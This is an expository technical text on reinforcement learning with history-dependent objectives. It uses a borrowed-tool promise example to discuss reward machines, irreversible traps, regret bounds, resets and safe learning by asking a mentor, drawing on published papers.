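Suppose an agent can walk between a tool owner's house and a workshop in one step. At the house it can borrow a tool, promising to take it to the workshop and bring it straight back. A simplified version of the machine for the borrowed tool has three memory states: free, owed and broken. If the agent lingers at the workshop with the tool, it breaks the promise.

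| Location and memory | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| house, free | workshop, free; or house, owed (by borrowing) |
| workshop, free | house, free |
| house, owed | workshop, owed; or house, free (by handing the tool back) |
| workshop, owed | house, free (on time); or workshop, broken (by lingering) |
| workshop, broken | house, broken |
| house, broken | workshop, broken |

The world itself has a diameter of 1, but once the agent enters "broken", it can never reach four of the six product states. The travel time from "house, broken" to "house, free" is therefore infinite, and so is the diameter of the product process. The usual regret bound is proportional to the diameter, so it no longer guarantees anything. The sharper bound that Bourel and colleagues prove for machines with fixed rules doesn't help either, because it depends on the travel time between the memory states that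 can come next. From "workshop, owed", those states are "free" and "broken", and no route leads from "broken" to "free".

Whether this region is a trap depends on the rewards. Suppose the owner gives 3 points for each tool returned on time, but nothing after a broken promise. Borrowing, walking out and walking back take three steps, so a careful agent averages 1 point per step. An agent that has broken its promise averages 0, and its regret grows by 1 at every step. If the owner instead deducted 10 points for the breach and kept rewarding later returns, the agent would lose little more than those 10 points. The diameter is infinite in both cases, so the standard guarantee is missing in both, but the diameter doesn't measure how many points the agent loses through a breach.

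### Finding out whether a road is open

Suppose two roads lead back from the workshop. The toll road is always open, but taking it deducts 1 point. The free road has an unknown probability of being blocked each time, and an agent that finds it blocked loses a step at the workshop. If the agent has the tool, it then breaks its promise.

An agent that always pays the toll averages 2/3 of a point per step. An agent that always uses the free road earns 1 point per step if the road is never blocked. If the road is ever blocked, that agent will eventually break its promise and earn nothing from then on. A learner that never tries the free road may therefore lose a third of a point per step forever, but testing the road with the tool may break its promise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that regret can grow more slowly than time only if the agent can recover from mistakes.

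A learner is better off if it knows the reward machine and lacks only the world's probabilities. It can test the free road without the tool, when a blockage wastes only one step, and work out what the same blockage would have meant with the tool. A learner that doesn't know the machine may have to break a promise to find out that the machine's "broken" state is permanent.

Testing reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the road is blocked 1% of the time, the learner has a 99% chance of seeing a blockage within 500 crossings. But it would probably miss a one-in-a-million blockage, and if it then trusted the road, it would eventually fail to meet its guarantee. Testing before every job isn't worthwhile, because even one empty-handed trip per job lowers the average reward to 3/5, less than the learner would earn by using the toll road. Testing without the tool is also useless if the danger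 comes from carrying it, for example on a footbridge that can't bear the extra weight.

A learner that knows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are, may be able to avoid the trap. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) describe a two-phase approach to rules about what must never happen in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*. The designer first removes every action that could lead to a violation, and the agent then learns as usual with the remaining actions. In the example, the agent may no longer stay at the workshop with the tool or carry it along the free road. It can travel between any two of the four remaining states in at most three steps, so the usual regret bound applies to this restricted problem. If the free road was in fact always open, the restriction loses the agent a third of a point per step. If every road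 might be blocked, the only safe choice is never to take the tool to the workshop.

### Restoring communication

The product process can also lose communication when the agent has done nothing wrong. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a). If a means "at the house", the formula requires the agent to eventually stay at the house forever or stay away from it forever. The automaton has a separate accepting state for each option, and no run can visit both. The agent can still walk back and forth, but it can't undo its choice of accepting state.

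This permanence is only a matter of bookkeeping, and Kazemi and colleagues remove it with an extra action that returns the automaton to its starting state without changing the world. Their reward machine pays

1 for an accepting transition, c for a reset (where c is negative), and 0 otherwise.

If the world is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, then the new product process is communicating too. From any state, the agent can return to its starting location, reset the automaton, and then reach any state it could have reached at the start.

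The penalty for resetting must be large enough that a policy that keeps resetting scores worse than one that stops. A policy that resets once every 100 steps earns at most 1 point on each of the other 99. With a penalty of 100, its average is at most (99 − 100)/100 = −0.01, while a policy that stops resetting averages at least 0. In general, a penalty above 1/p is enough, where p is a lower bound on how often a policy resets if it never stops. This applies to policies that choose their actions from the product state alone. An agent with unlimited memory could reset less and less often, earn the best average and still violate the formula. Since p depends on the unknown world, the designer can't calculate a sufficient penalty in advance.

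The agent satisfies the formula after its last reset, but the steps it took before that reset are still part of the same sequence. The proof therefore requires absolute liveness, which means that a sequence satisfying the formula still satisfies it after any finite series of steps is added to the start. A satisfiable formula φ has this property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ. In a communicating world, the highest achievable probability of satisfying such a formula is either 0 or 1.

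Kazemi and colleagues prove that, for absolutely live formulas in communicating worlds, differential Q-learning with a suitable penalty converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The learner needs only one unbroken run. Their extension to weakly communicating worlds also requires that any run satisfying the formula still satisfies it after a finite opening is removed. Both results guarantee convergence in the limit but don't bound the number of mistakes the learner makes along the way.

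The experiments compared the new method with two earlier ones, which use discounted rewards, on ten simulated worlds. The worlds had between 4 and 2,592 states, and their products had between 29 and 15,426. Each method ran with 200 random settings per world, and each run lasted 10 million steps without restarts. In every world, the new method satisfied the formula with probability 1 under at least some settings, while the earlier methods failed under every setting in many worlds.

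The new method's advantage is that it doesn't need restarts, not that it is generally faster. When the earlier methods could restart and the researchers tuned all the settings by hand, the new method was fastest in three worlds and tied in a fourth. It took 1.0 seconds in one small world, versus 9.9 and 20.2 for the others, but 16.4 seconds in a large grid, versus 3.1 and 3.5.

In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) present a method that handles any linear temporal logic (LTL) formula but relies on restarts. They prove that, if the minimum transition probability is known, the total shortfall in the probability of satisfying the formula grows only as √K over K episodes. Because of the restarts, violating the formula affects only one episode, provided that each restart resets the memory as well as the environment.

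### Which values survive

Many ordinary values aren't absolutely live. In this table, "kept" is true at every step on which the agent breaks no promise:

| What the owner wants | Formula | Absolutely live? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never breaks a promise | G kept | no |
| From some point on, the agent keeps every promise | F G kept | yes |
| The agent returns a tool again and again | G F returned | yes |
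| The agent apologises at some point | F apologised | yes |
| The agent eventually returns every tool it borrows | G (borrowed → F returned) | no |

"Never breaks a promise" fails because adding an opening with one broken promise makes it false. The last formula also fails, because an agent that never borrows or returns anything satisfies it, but would violate it if we added an opening in which the agent borrows a tool.

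Kazemi and colleagues point out that we can replace any formula φ with F φ, which is absolutely live if φ can be satisfied. But this can change the meaning a lot. "Never breaks a promise" becomes "from some point on, keeps every promise", which an agent can satisfy even after breaking a million promises. The hundred-step promise, which covers only tools borrowed in the first hundred steps, becomes even weaker. An agent that borrowed nothing for a little over a hundred steps would satisfy the new formula, even if it broke every promise it made afterwards.

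"Returns a tool again and again" sets no limit on delays, though it sounds more demanding. Kazemi and colleagues also study agents that maximise a separate reward while satisfying a formula, and one of their examples, adapted here to the tool, shows the problem. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step of work with the tool, and returning it and fetching it again takes two steps. If the agent works for k steps between returns, it averages k/(k + 2) points per step, or 0.98 for k = 98. By making each loan longer than the last, it can push its average towards 1 and still satisfy the formula.

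Fair sharing gives a similar result. An early imbalance, such as Ann's three extra doughnuts, doesn't prevent long-term fairness, but it does prevent periodic fairness unless the agent later evens out the totals.

If a continuation satisfies an absolutely live formula by itself, it also satisfies the formula after any history. Earlier events can therefore help, as when an apology completes the task, but they can't ruin it. For weakly communicating worlds, Kazemi and colleagues need stricter formulas, where adding or removing a finite opening doesn't change whether the formula is satisfied. Changing the history then can't reverse the ranking of two continuations, so by the two-histories test the preference doesn't depend on the past. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't cover an owner who cares whether the agent has ever broken a promise.

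### Repair and forgiveness

We can also restore communication by adding a way out of "broken". Suppose the agent can apologise at the house, and the owner accepts with probability 1/20 at each step, which returns the memory to "free" after 20 steps on average. The longest journey is now from "workshop, broken" to "workshop, owed". It takes one step to reach the house, an average of 20 to be forgiven, one to borrow the tool and one to return to the workshop. The diameter is 23, so the regret bounds apply again. If the owner takes 200 steps on average to forgive, the diameter is 203 and the usual bound is almost nine times larger.

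But repair also changes which policy is best. Suppose the free road is blocked 1% of the time. Without repair, the agent should take the toll road and earn 2/3 of a point per step. With repair, it can earn about 0.93 by taking the free road, breaking one promise in a hundred and apologising each time. The toll road is better only if forgiveness takes more than about 144 steps, or if it still takes 20 but the owner also deducts more than about 83 points per breach. An owner who forgives accidents may still object to this policy because the agent chooses the free road expecting to be forgiven.

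Work on the logic of duties gives one reason to doubt that repair should lead back to "free". *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) discusses obligations that arise when someone violates another obligation, such as a duty in a commercial contract to pay compensation for a delay. It points out that even if the person meets the new obligation, the situation remains worse than ideal. A breach with repair should therefore rank below no breach but above a breach without repair.

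A transition back to "free" is compatible with this ranking if the agent loses points for the breach and the apology doesn't restore them. The transition means only that the owner now wants the same things as if the agent had kept its promise. We can check this with the two-histories test, applied to what happens after an accepted apology. If the owner is willing to lend the same tools on the same terms, "free" is the right memory state. If the owner now insists on the toll road, the machine needs a separate "forgiven" state. If the agent can then never regain a clean record, the diameter is infinite again, and the agent permanently loses whatever reward the stricter terms take away.

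Repair sometimes restores the earlier situation. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent that slips on its way to a checkpoint then has a duty to return to the start and try again. Trust is less predictable. The laboratory study *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) found that people's trust recovered after untrustworthy behaviour if they then saw a consistent series of trustworthy actions. But when the behaviour also involved deception, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and good conduct. A machine for someone who reacts this way might need a path back to its earlier state after a tool is returned late, but no such path if the borrower lies about it.

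It also matters who controls the transition. In Kazemi and colleagues' construction, the agent can reset the automaton whenever it accepts the penalty. That is harmless when the memory records only where the agent intends to settle, but with a promise, the agent would in effect be forgiving itself. Requiring a label such as "apology accepted" leaves the decision to the owner. The agent then may not know whether it can leave the "broken" state, because a forgiving owner and an unforgiving one can behave identically until the agent first breaks a promise.

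## What can be guaranteed when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner may find out whether an owner forgives mistakes only when it is too late. No algorithm can avoid this problem without some extra assumption, and two worlds that look the same at first are enough to prove it.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent must keep a promise to return a tool while the tool's owner is away. It can leave the tool on the doorstep or with a neighbour, and it has never tried either. In World 1, the owner accepts the doorstep but regards leaving the tool with the neighbour as a broken promise. In World 2, the reverse is true. The agent earns nothing on the first step. After that, it earns 1 point per step forever if it kept the promise, and nothing if it broke the promise.

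Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the doorstep. Nothing it has seen so far differs between the worlds, so p is the same in both. The best policy for either world earns T − 1 points in T steps, so the agent's expected regret is

World 1: (1 − p)(T − 1)

World 2: p(T − 1)

The agent's expected losses in the two worlds add up to T − 1 points, so it must lose at least (T − 1)/2 in one of them, which is 500 points over 1,001 steps. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin loses exactly (T − 1)/2 on average in both worlds, and one that always makes the same choice loses all T − 1 points in one of them. Putting off the choice doesn't help either, because even if the agent could earn half a point per step by waiting, it would lose about half a point per step in both worlds if it waited forever.

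Jan Leike gives a version of this argument, due to Marcus Hutter, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In both papers, the trap is part of the world. But in the tool example, the agent can walk back from either house, and the two worlds are physically identical, differing only in what the owner counts as keeping the promise.

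The proof relies on four premises:

- The learner has no prior knowledge. If it could rule out one of the worlds, it would know which action to choose.
- It can't reset the world, so it makes this choice only once.
- Nobody advises it. A single truthful answer from the owner would be enough.
- We compare it with the policy that was best from the start, which goes on earning 1 point per step after the learner has lost everything.

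Any guarantee of low regret that covers both worlds has to give up at least one of these.

### Judging the learner from where it ends up

The last premise is the easiest to change, because it is only a choice of yardstick. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of a given class,

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

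Here hₜ is the history up to step t, V* is the best discounted value any policy could achieve after that history, and V^π is the value the learner's policy achieves. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between V* and V^π, averaged over the first t steps, goes to zero as t grows. The learner can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps on which it makes them shrinks to zero.

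This framework suits history-dependent preferences in one respect, because the next reward may depend on the whole history and nobody has to work out which memory states are needed. But both values are measured from hₜ, whatever the learner did to get there. If the agent chooses wrongly in World 1, both values are zero from the second step onwards, so the agent meets even the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent still counts as optimal if it deliberately enters a "hell" it can't escape, and that PAC algorithms have the same problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step.

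Some guarantees have this weakness even though they use the word "regret". For discounted rewards, *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) defines regret as

Regret(T) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state that the learner itself has reached. With γ = 0.9, the agent that tosses a coin has a discounted regret of 4.5, all of it from the first step, and this total never grows. Its average-reward regret after a million steps is about 500,000. Plaut and colleagues object that measures of this kind allow a catastrophe as long as the learner does as well as possible afterwards.

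Asymptotic optimality can also make a catastrophe more likely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world. They prove that if the true world doesn't offer such an agent nearly maximal rewards forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

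The proof considers an agent that has tried some course of action a hundred times and then stops. Its experience is consistent with a computable world in which the next attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. An agent that never makes that attempt is not optimal in that world, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that it hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this is below 1% after 500 attempts.

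Suppose an agent borrows tools and promises to return them on time. By the theorem, it will eventually break a promise unless people stop lending to it, because each loan gives it another chance to keep a tool too long. Similarly, an agent that works near a unique statue will eventually either smash it or lose the opportunity to do so. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can rule out in advance the worlds in which smashing the statue is rewarded, but that requires prior knowledge.

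No agent that could run on a computer meets the strong standard in all computable worlds. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can meet it for any computable way of discounting. Inq, the agent in the 2019 paper, meets it by exploring at random, but Inq is not computable. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about the world by doing so, and this exploration also leads it into mistakes that cannot be undone.

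### Knowing something about the world

A learner can also have beliefs about which world it is in. If it is 90% sure of World 1, it should choose the doorstep, and it estimates its expected regret as 0.1(T − 1). But if it is in World 2, its regret is T − 1. A prior belief therefore gives a guarantee on average over the worlds the learner thinks possible, and how reliable that guarantee is depends on how accurate the belief is.

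A learner's prior beliefs can at least allow it to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With their choice of prior and γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is better than never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, trying again is worth at most 0.46 per step, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so it should never try again. This agent isn't asymptotically optimal and may miss a better reward, but it doesn't need to try everything. However, Leike proves that a badly chosen prior can make such an agent stick to almost any policy that gets some reward, because it expects disaster if it does anything else.

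Most regret bounds instead assume that the world contains no traps. A communicating process meets this assumption, but Leike proposes a more general condition, called recoverability. Let π* be the best policy for the true world. The world is recoverable if

the largest difference, over all policies π, between E[V*(hₜ)] after following π* and E[V*(hₜ)] after following π

goes to zero as t grows. In other words, one agent acts optimally for t − 1 steps while another acts as badly as possible, and then both act optimally. The difference between their prospects has to vanish if t is large enough. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so they measure a weighted average of future rewards.

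Ergodicity, as Leike uses the term, requires the agent to return to its starting state whatever policy it follows. Recoverability requires only that the best policy can make up for the damage, whether or not the agent returns to any particular state. Recoverability therefore distinguishes two cases that both have an infinite diameter. If an owner deducts 10 points for a breach and then rewards later returns as before, the loss can be recoverable even though the breach stays on the agent's record. If the owner withholds all later rewards, the loss is not recoverable.

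Whether a world is recoverable also depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose a careful agent earns 1 point per step, while one that has broken a promise earns nothing for 20 steps and then 1 point per step again. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the breach always costs the same share of the agent's future value. The share shrinks if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, for example by giving the reward at step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, one of the schemes that Leike considers:

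| Step at which the breach happens | Share of value lost, γ = 0.9 | Share lost with a growing horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Leike proves that any finite, weakly communicating world is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit. If the world is recoverable and the horizon grows more slowly than t, then a learner whose expected gap V* − V^π goes to zero also has regret that grows more slowly than T. Thompson sampling is one method that achieves this. The learner draws a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for a while, and then draws again. The theorem gives no rate, so we can't use it to work out how long the learner will need.

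The condition fails for an unforgiving owner under any discounting scheme, because an agent that has broken its promise can never regain its earlier prospects. It also fails when an agent destroys an irreplaceable object that the owner would have kept benefiting from. The condition holds if the owner counts the destruction once and then wants the same things as before. But the destruction then has a negligible effect on the guarantee, because any finite loss becomes negligible when divided by a large enough T.

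*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) allows a process to be non-communicating in a different way. Designers often list states that can never occur. For instance, only 26 of the 50 combinations of location and memory for the borrowed tool can occur. The optimistic algorithm UCRL2 treats any unvisited state as offering the highest possible reward, so it can keep trying to reach impossible states forever, in which case its regret grows linearly.

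Their algorithm, TUCRL, gives up on such states, though only for a time. If the learner has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/SA) times by step t without reaching an unvisited state, TUCRL assumes that the action can't lead to one. With 50 states and four actions, this takes about 71 attempts after a million steps. The threshold rises with t, so the algorithm later reconsiders actions that it has rarely tried. In a simulated taxi problem where 100 of the 500 listed states were unreachable, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned to act well. Its regret is at most of the order of

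D_C · √(Γ · S_C · A · T)

plus a start-up loss that grows only logarithmically with T. D_C and S_C are the diameter and number of states of the part that the learner can reach, and Γ is the largest number of states in that part that can follow any one action.

Fruit and colleagues' proof for TUCRL assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can enter, although they present the algorithm as one for any finite process. Their bound therefore doesn't apply to an irreparable promise, where the agent can enter "broken" but can't get back to "free". TUCRL handles states that the agent can never enter, which doesn't help when it can enter a state and never leave. Fruit and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent starts in a state that it will leave permanently.

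### Starting again

A learner that can reset the world needs no assumption about traps. In the two worlds, it tries the doorstep, sees the result, returns to the start and chooses correctly from then on. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm for LTL formulas uses resets this way. Its regret is the total shortfall in the probability of satisfying the formula from the starting state. Over K episodes, this regret grows only as √K.

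The algorithm first learns which transitions are possible at all. This is the step that needs a known minimum transition probability. From the possible transitions and the formula's automaton, it works out which regions the agent will never leave. It sorts them into good regions, where the agent can be sure of satisfying the formula, and bad ones. The task is then to reach a good region while avoiding the bad ones. In episode k, the algorithm does the following:

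1. Like UCRL2, it picks the most favourable transition probabilities that fit its data, together with the policy that then has the highest chance of reaching a good region.
2. It sets a deadline, Hₖ. This is the smallest number of steps after which, on those favourable probabilities, the chance of still not having reached a good region is at most 1/√k from any state.
3. It follows the policy until the agent reaches a good region or the deadline passes. If the agent enters a bad region, it goes back to the start and carries on with the same episode.

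Suppose the favourable probabilities give the agent a 10% chance of reaching a good region at each step. The deadline is then 22 steps in episode 100 and 44 steps in episode 10,000. Without a deadline, the agent could forever keep trying a route that doesn't exist.

The proof divides episodes into fast ones, which reach a good region in time, and slow ones, which don't. Each slow episode adds at most 1 to the regret. If the estimates were exact, the expected number of slow episodes would be at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K, which is less than 2√K. Estimation errors add more slow episodes and cause all the regret from fast ones. Both effects shrink as data accumulate, as in UCRL2, and each contributes regret of order √K in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

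The minimum probability also limits how long the deadlines can get, but this limit can be enormous. With the borrowed tool's 26 states, four actions, a minimum probability of 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case bound falls below one unit of regret per episode only after about 3 × 10³⁰ episodes. The deadlines may be much shorter in practice. If none exceeded 50 steps, about two billion episodes would be enough.

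With a real owner, putting the tool back in the shed doesn't reset the memory state. The next episode therefore starts in the "broken" state, so the proof no longer applies.

We could instead give the agent a new owner for each episode. The memory then starts afresh, provided that the owners don't talk to each other, but regret now measures how many more people the agent lets down than the best policy would. If it were exactly √K after K episodes, that would be 1,000 more people in a million. The average loss per person goes to zero as the number of owners grows, but the people let down early on gain nothing from the agent's later reliability. Objects raise the same question. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is a true reset, but replacing a statue is not, because the second statue is a new object that its owner may not accept as a replacement.

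### Trying actions without living with the results

A stronger kind of access lets the learner pick any state and action and see a random next state, as often as it likes, so it can learn what follows a broken promise without actually breaking one. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, study this setting because a learner that acts in a general process may get stuck in states with low rewards, so low regret cannot be guaranteed.

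Their algorithm samples every pair of state and action equally often, builds a model from the results, and finds the best policy for that model with a discount factor close to 1. With high probability, the policy's long-run average reward is within ε of the best from every starting state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of samples is

S · A · (B + H) / ε²

H, the span, measures how much the starting state affects the total reward under an optimal policy, after subtracting the long-run average reward earned from that state. B, a new quantity called the transient time, is the longest average time any policy can take, from any state, before the process settles among states that it will keep revisiting.

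Zurek and Chen explain the need for B with a small example, adapted here to the tool. Suppose a safe road earns half a point per step forever. A shortcut earns 1 point per step, but at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent breaks its promise and earns nothing from then on. The safe road is better in the long run. H is zero here because each starting state's long-run average accounts for all the difference between states. But the learner needs around 1,000 samples of the shortcut to be likely to see a breach, and B is 1,000. The discount factor also has to exceed about 0.999, or the shortcut will look better even to a learner that knows all the probabilities.

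With 26 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10 million samples if B + H is 1,000, and 10 billion if it is a million. Zurek and Chen prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their method needs an upper limit on B + H in advance to set the discount factor and the number of samples. They show that a useful limit on H can't, in general, be estimated from data, because two processes can look almost identical while one has a far larger span. To set the limit, the designer again has to know something about the rarest accident.

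Testing on a substitute or in a simulator works better for destroyed objects than for broken promises. A restorer can test a solvent on a scrap of similar canvas, and a good simulator can show what happens when a statue falls. The reliability of these samples depends on how closely the test resembles the real thing. For a promise, a learner that knows the reward machine can work out what each step would have meant in every memory state. But Zurek and Chen assume that the learner knows the rewards, and what the owner would want after a breach is part of the reward. A simulator can show the agent returning a tool late, but someone has to specify whether the owner would forgive the delay.

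## Learning safely by asking for help

If an agent can't safely test whether to leave a borrowed tool on the doorstep or with a neighbour, it can ask someone who knows the owner. It then does what that person would do, and never has to see what the other choice would have led to. No unaided learner can succeed in both of the two worlds, but an agent that asks can tell them apart before it acts, because the person's answer is different in each.

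Plaut and colleagues turn this idea into a general guarantee. Their learner can ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current state. An agent could match the mentor exactly by asking at every step, so the learner must also become self-sufficient. Both its regret and its number of questions must grow more slowly than the number of steps, T.

### What the guarantee assumes

The world may be multichain, is never reset, and may have infinitely many states, each described by n numbers. The learner doesn't observe rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions. Its regret is the reward the mentor would earn in T steps from the same starting point, minus the reward the learner earns. The mentor's reward is computed from the states the mentor would reach, so if the learner breaks the promise and the mentor would not have, the regret includes the resulting loss at every later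 step.

In an infinite world the agent may never meet the same state twice, so an answer is useful only if it carries over to similar states. Suppose the agent has to take the tool home across a river, either by a footbridge or by a longer toll road, and the state is the water level. If the mentor used the bridge at 1.20 metres, using it at 1.21 metres should be almost as safe. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Writing M(s) for the mentor's action in state s, it requires

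‖P(· | s, M(s)) − P(· | s, M(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The left side is the most that the probability of any event at the next step can change if the agent copies what the mentor did in s′ instead of doing what the mentor would do in s. The right side is the distance between the two states times a constant L, which the agent doesn't need to know.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that isn't too complex, such as rules of the form "take the toll road whenever the water is above a certain level", where the agent doesn't know the level. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, d. With two actions, d is the largest number of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of choices. For the water-level rules, d is 1. This version of the theorem also limits how predictable the next state can be. No set of states may be more than 1/σ times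 as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution.

Local generalization is not enough alone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that asks less and less often does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe. They also prove that a simple class of policies doesn't help without local generalization.

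### From few mistakes to low regret

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it checks its stored answers for a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor chose the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores it. Even a wrong prediction therefore leads only to an action that the mentor chose in a very similar situation.

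The proof uses three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. For a million steps and a state described by one number, ε in the theorem is 0.001, and the agent asks roughly 31,600 questions at random times, in addition to those it asks in unfamiliar states.

The first reduction starts from a standard problem in which the learner sees the mentor's action after every prediction. Known algorithms make about d log T + 1/σ mistakes on this problem, because the class contains the mentor's policy, which is always right. If the learner sees the mentor's action at only k random steps, the expected number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k, which is about 32 here.

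The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. In a familiar state, a wrong action raises the chance of irreparable harm by at most Lε, or 0.001L. Over the whole run, the total added risk is at most about 0.03 · L · (d log T + 1/σ). This total goes to zero as T grows, which is a much stronger guarantee than a falling average.

The third reduction gets from low risk to high reward by splitting the regret into two parts:

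- State-based regret is what the mentor earns on its own course, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent reaches.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there.

If the agent breaks its promise by leaving the tool with the neighbour, its action-based regret is zero and the whole loss of T − 1 is state-based. The first step gives no reward whatever the agent does, and afterwards the mentor couldn't get any reward in the agent's position either.

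Action-based regret stays low because the agent makes few mistakes and loses at most 1 point on each. For state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues add up how much the mistakes have shifted the probabilities of the agent's states away from the mentor's. At any step, this shift is at most the total risk from the second reduction, so over T steps the agent loses at most T times that risk. In the example, a risk of about 0.0316 times a million steps gives about 31,600, before the other factors.

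In general, the regret is at most of the order of

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

The number of questions has a bound with the same power of T, multiplied by a factor that depends on d, σ and the size of the region containing the states. The power alone gives:

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Power of T after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 10⁸ |
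| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 7 | 422,000 | 10³² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

### Adding the past to the state

If the mentor's preferences depend on history, the state has to include the relevant history. Suppose the mentor hurries home when a promise is due and lingers at the workshop otherwise. If the state omits the promise, the mentor seems to act differently in the same state, and no policy in the learner's class fits the mentor's answers.

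Each number added to the state raises n. If two numbers describe the world, adding one for each of five promises raises n from 2 to 7 and more than quadruples the bound for a million steps. Tracking fair sharing also raises n, because the state needs a running total for each person.

This may overstate the effect of simple memories, because the exponent is calculated as if every number were continuous. Five promises, each either intact or broken, have only 32 combinations, so a proof designed for such memories could probably replace the higher exponent with a factor of 32. But the memory also affects σ. The memory follows a fixed rule, so the next combination can have probability 1, while at least one of the 32 has a reference probability of 1/32 or less. If the agent can reach every combination with certainty, 1/σ is at least 32.

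The similarity measure causes a further problem because two histories can differ only in a single promise. Suppose lingering at the workshop is harmless when the agent has promised nothing, but certain to break a promise that is due. If the agent is in the second situation and copies the mentor's behaviour from the first, the next state changes completely. The left side of the local generalization condition is then 1, so the two states must be at least 1/L apart.

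If ten numbers encode the state and the agent runs for a million steps, ε is about 0.28. If the encoding puts the two states only 0.1 apart, the agent may treat them as the same, linger, and break the promise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because L must then be at least 10, which makes the bound on regret larger than the total reward available. Putting the states further apart prevents the confusion, but the agent then has to ask the mentor again when a promise is due, because answers given when none was due no longer help.

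The theorem doesn't require similar states to have similar *rewards*, so a one-off penalty that depends on a single promise is not a problem. The condition matters for a permanent breach because the breach changes the memory state, which is part of the transition.

### Other ways to use a mentor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes more about the mentor and gets a stronger result. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least some small chance of taking a best action. The learner starts with N hypotheses about how the world works and what the mentor does, and chooses among them by Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. If not, it lets the mentor act for that step. In the example of the doorstep and the neighbour, letting the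 mentor act once is enough, because a safe mentor would never leave the tool on the doorstep in the world where that breaks the promise.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so the learner can do much better than its mentor. The regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of handovers grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million steps, these powers are about 31,600 and 32. But the regret bound is also proportional to N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so it guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about N⁶ steps. If each of ten owners might be forgiving or unforgiving, there are 1,024 hypotheses and N⁶ is about 10¹⁸.

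In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) have the learner specify a policy and request a roll-out, which shows what happens if someone follows that policy, rather than rely on a mentor's judgement. For a large class of multichain processes, the learner's regret grows as √T and the roll-outs take on the order of log T steps in total. Plaut and colleagues object that both quantities can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. Promises are also hard to test this way, since a real roll-out may let the owner down.

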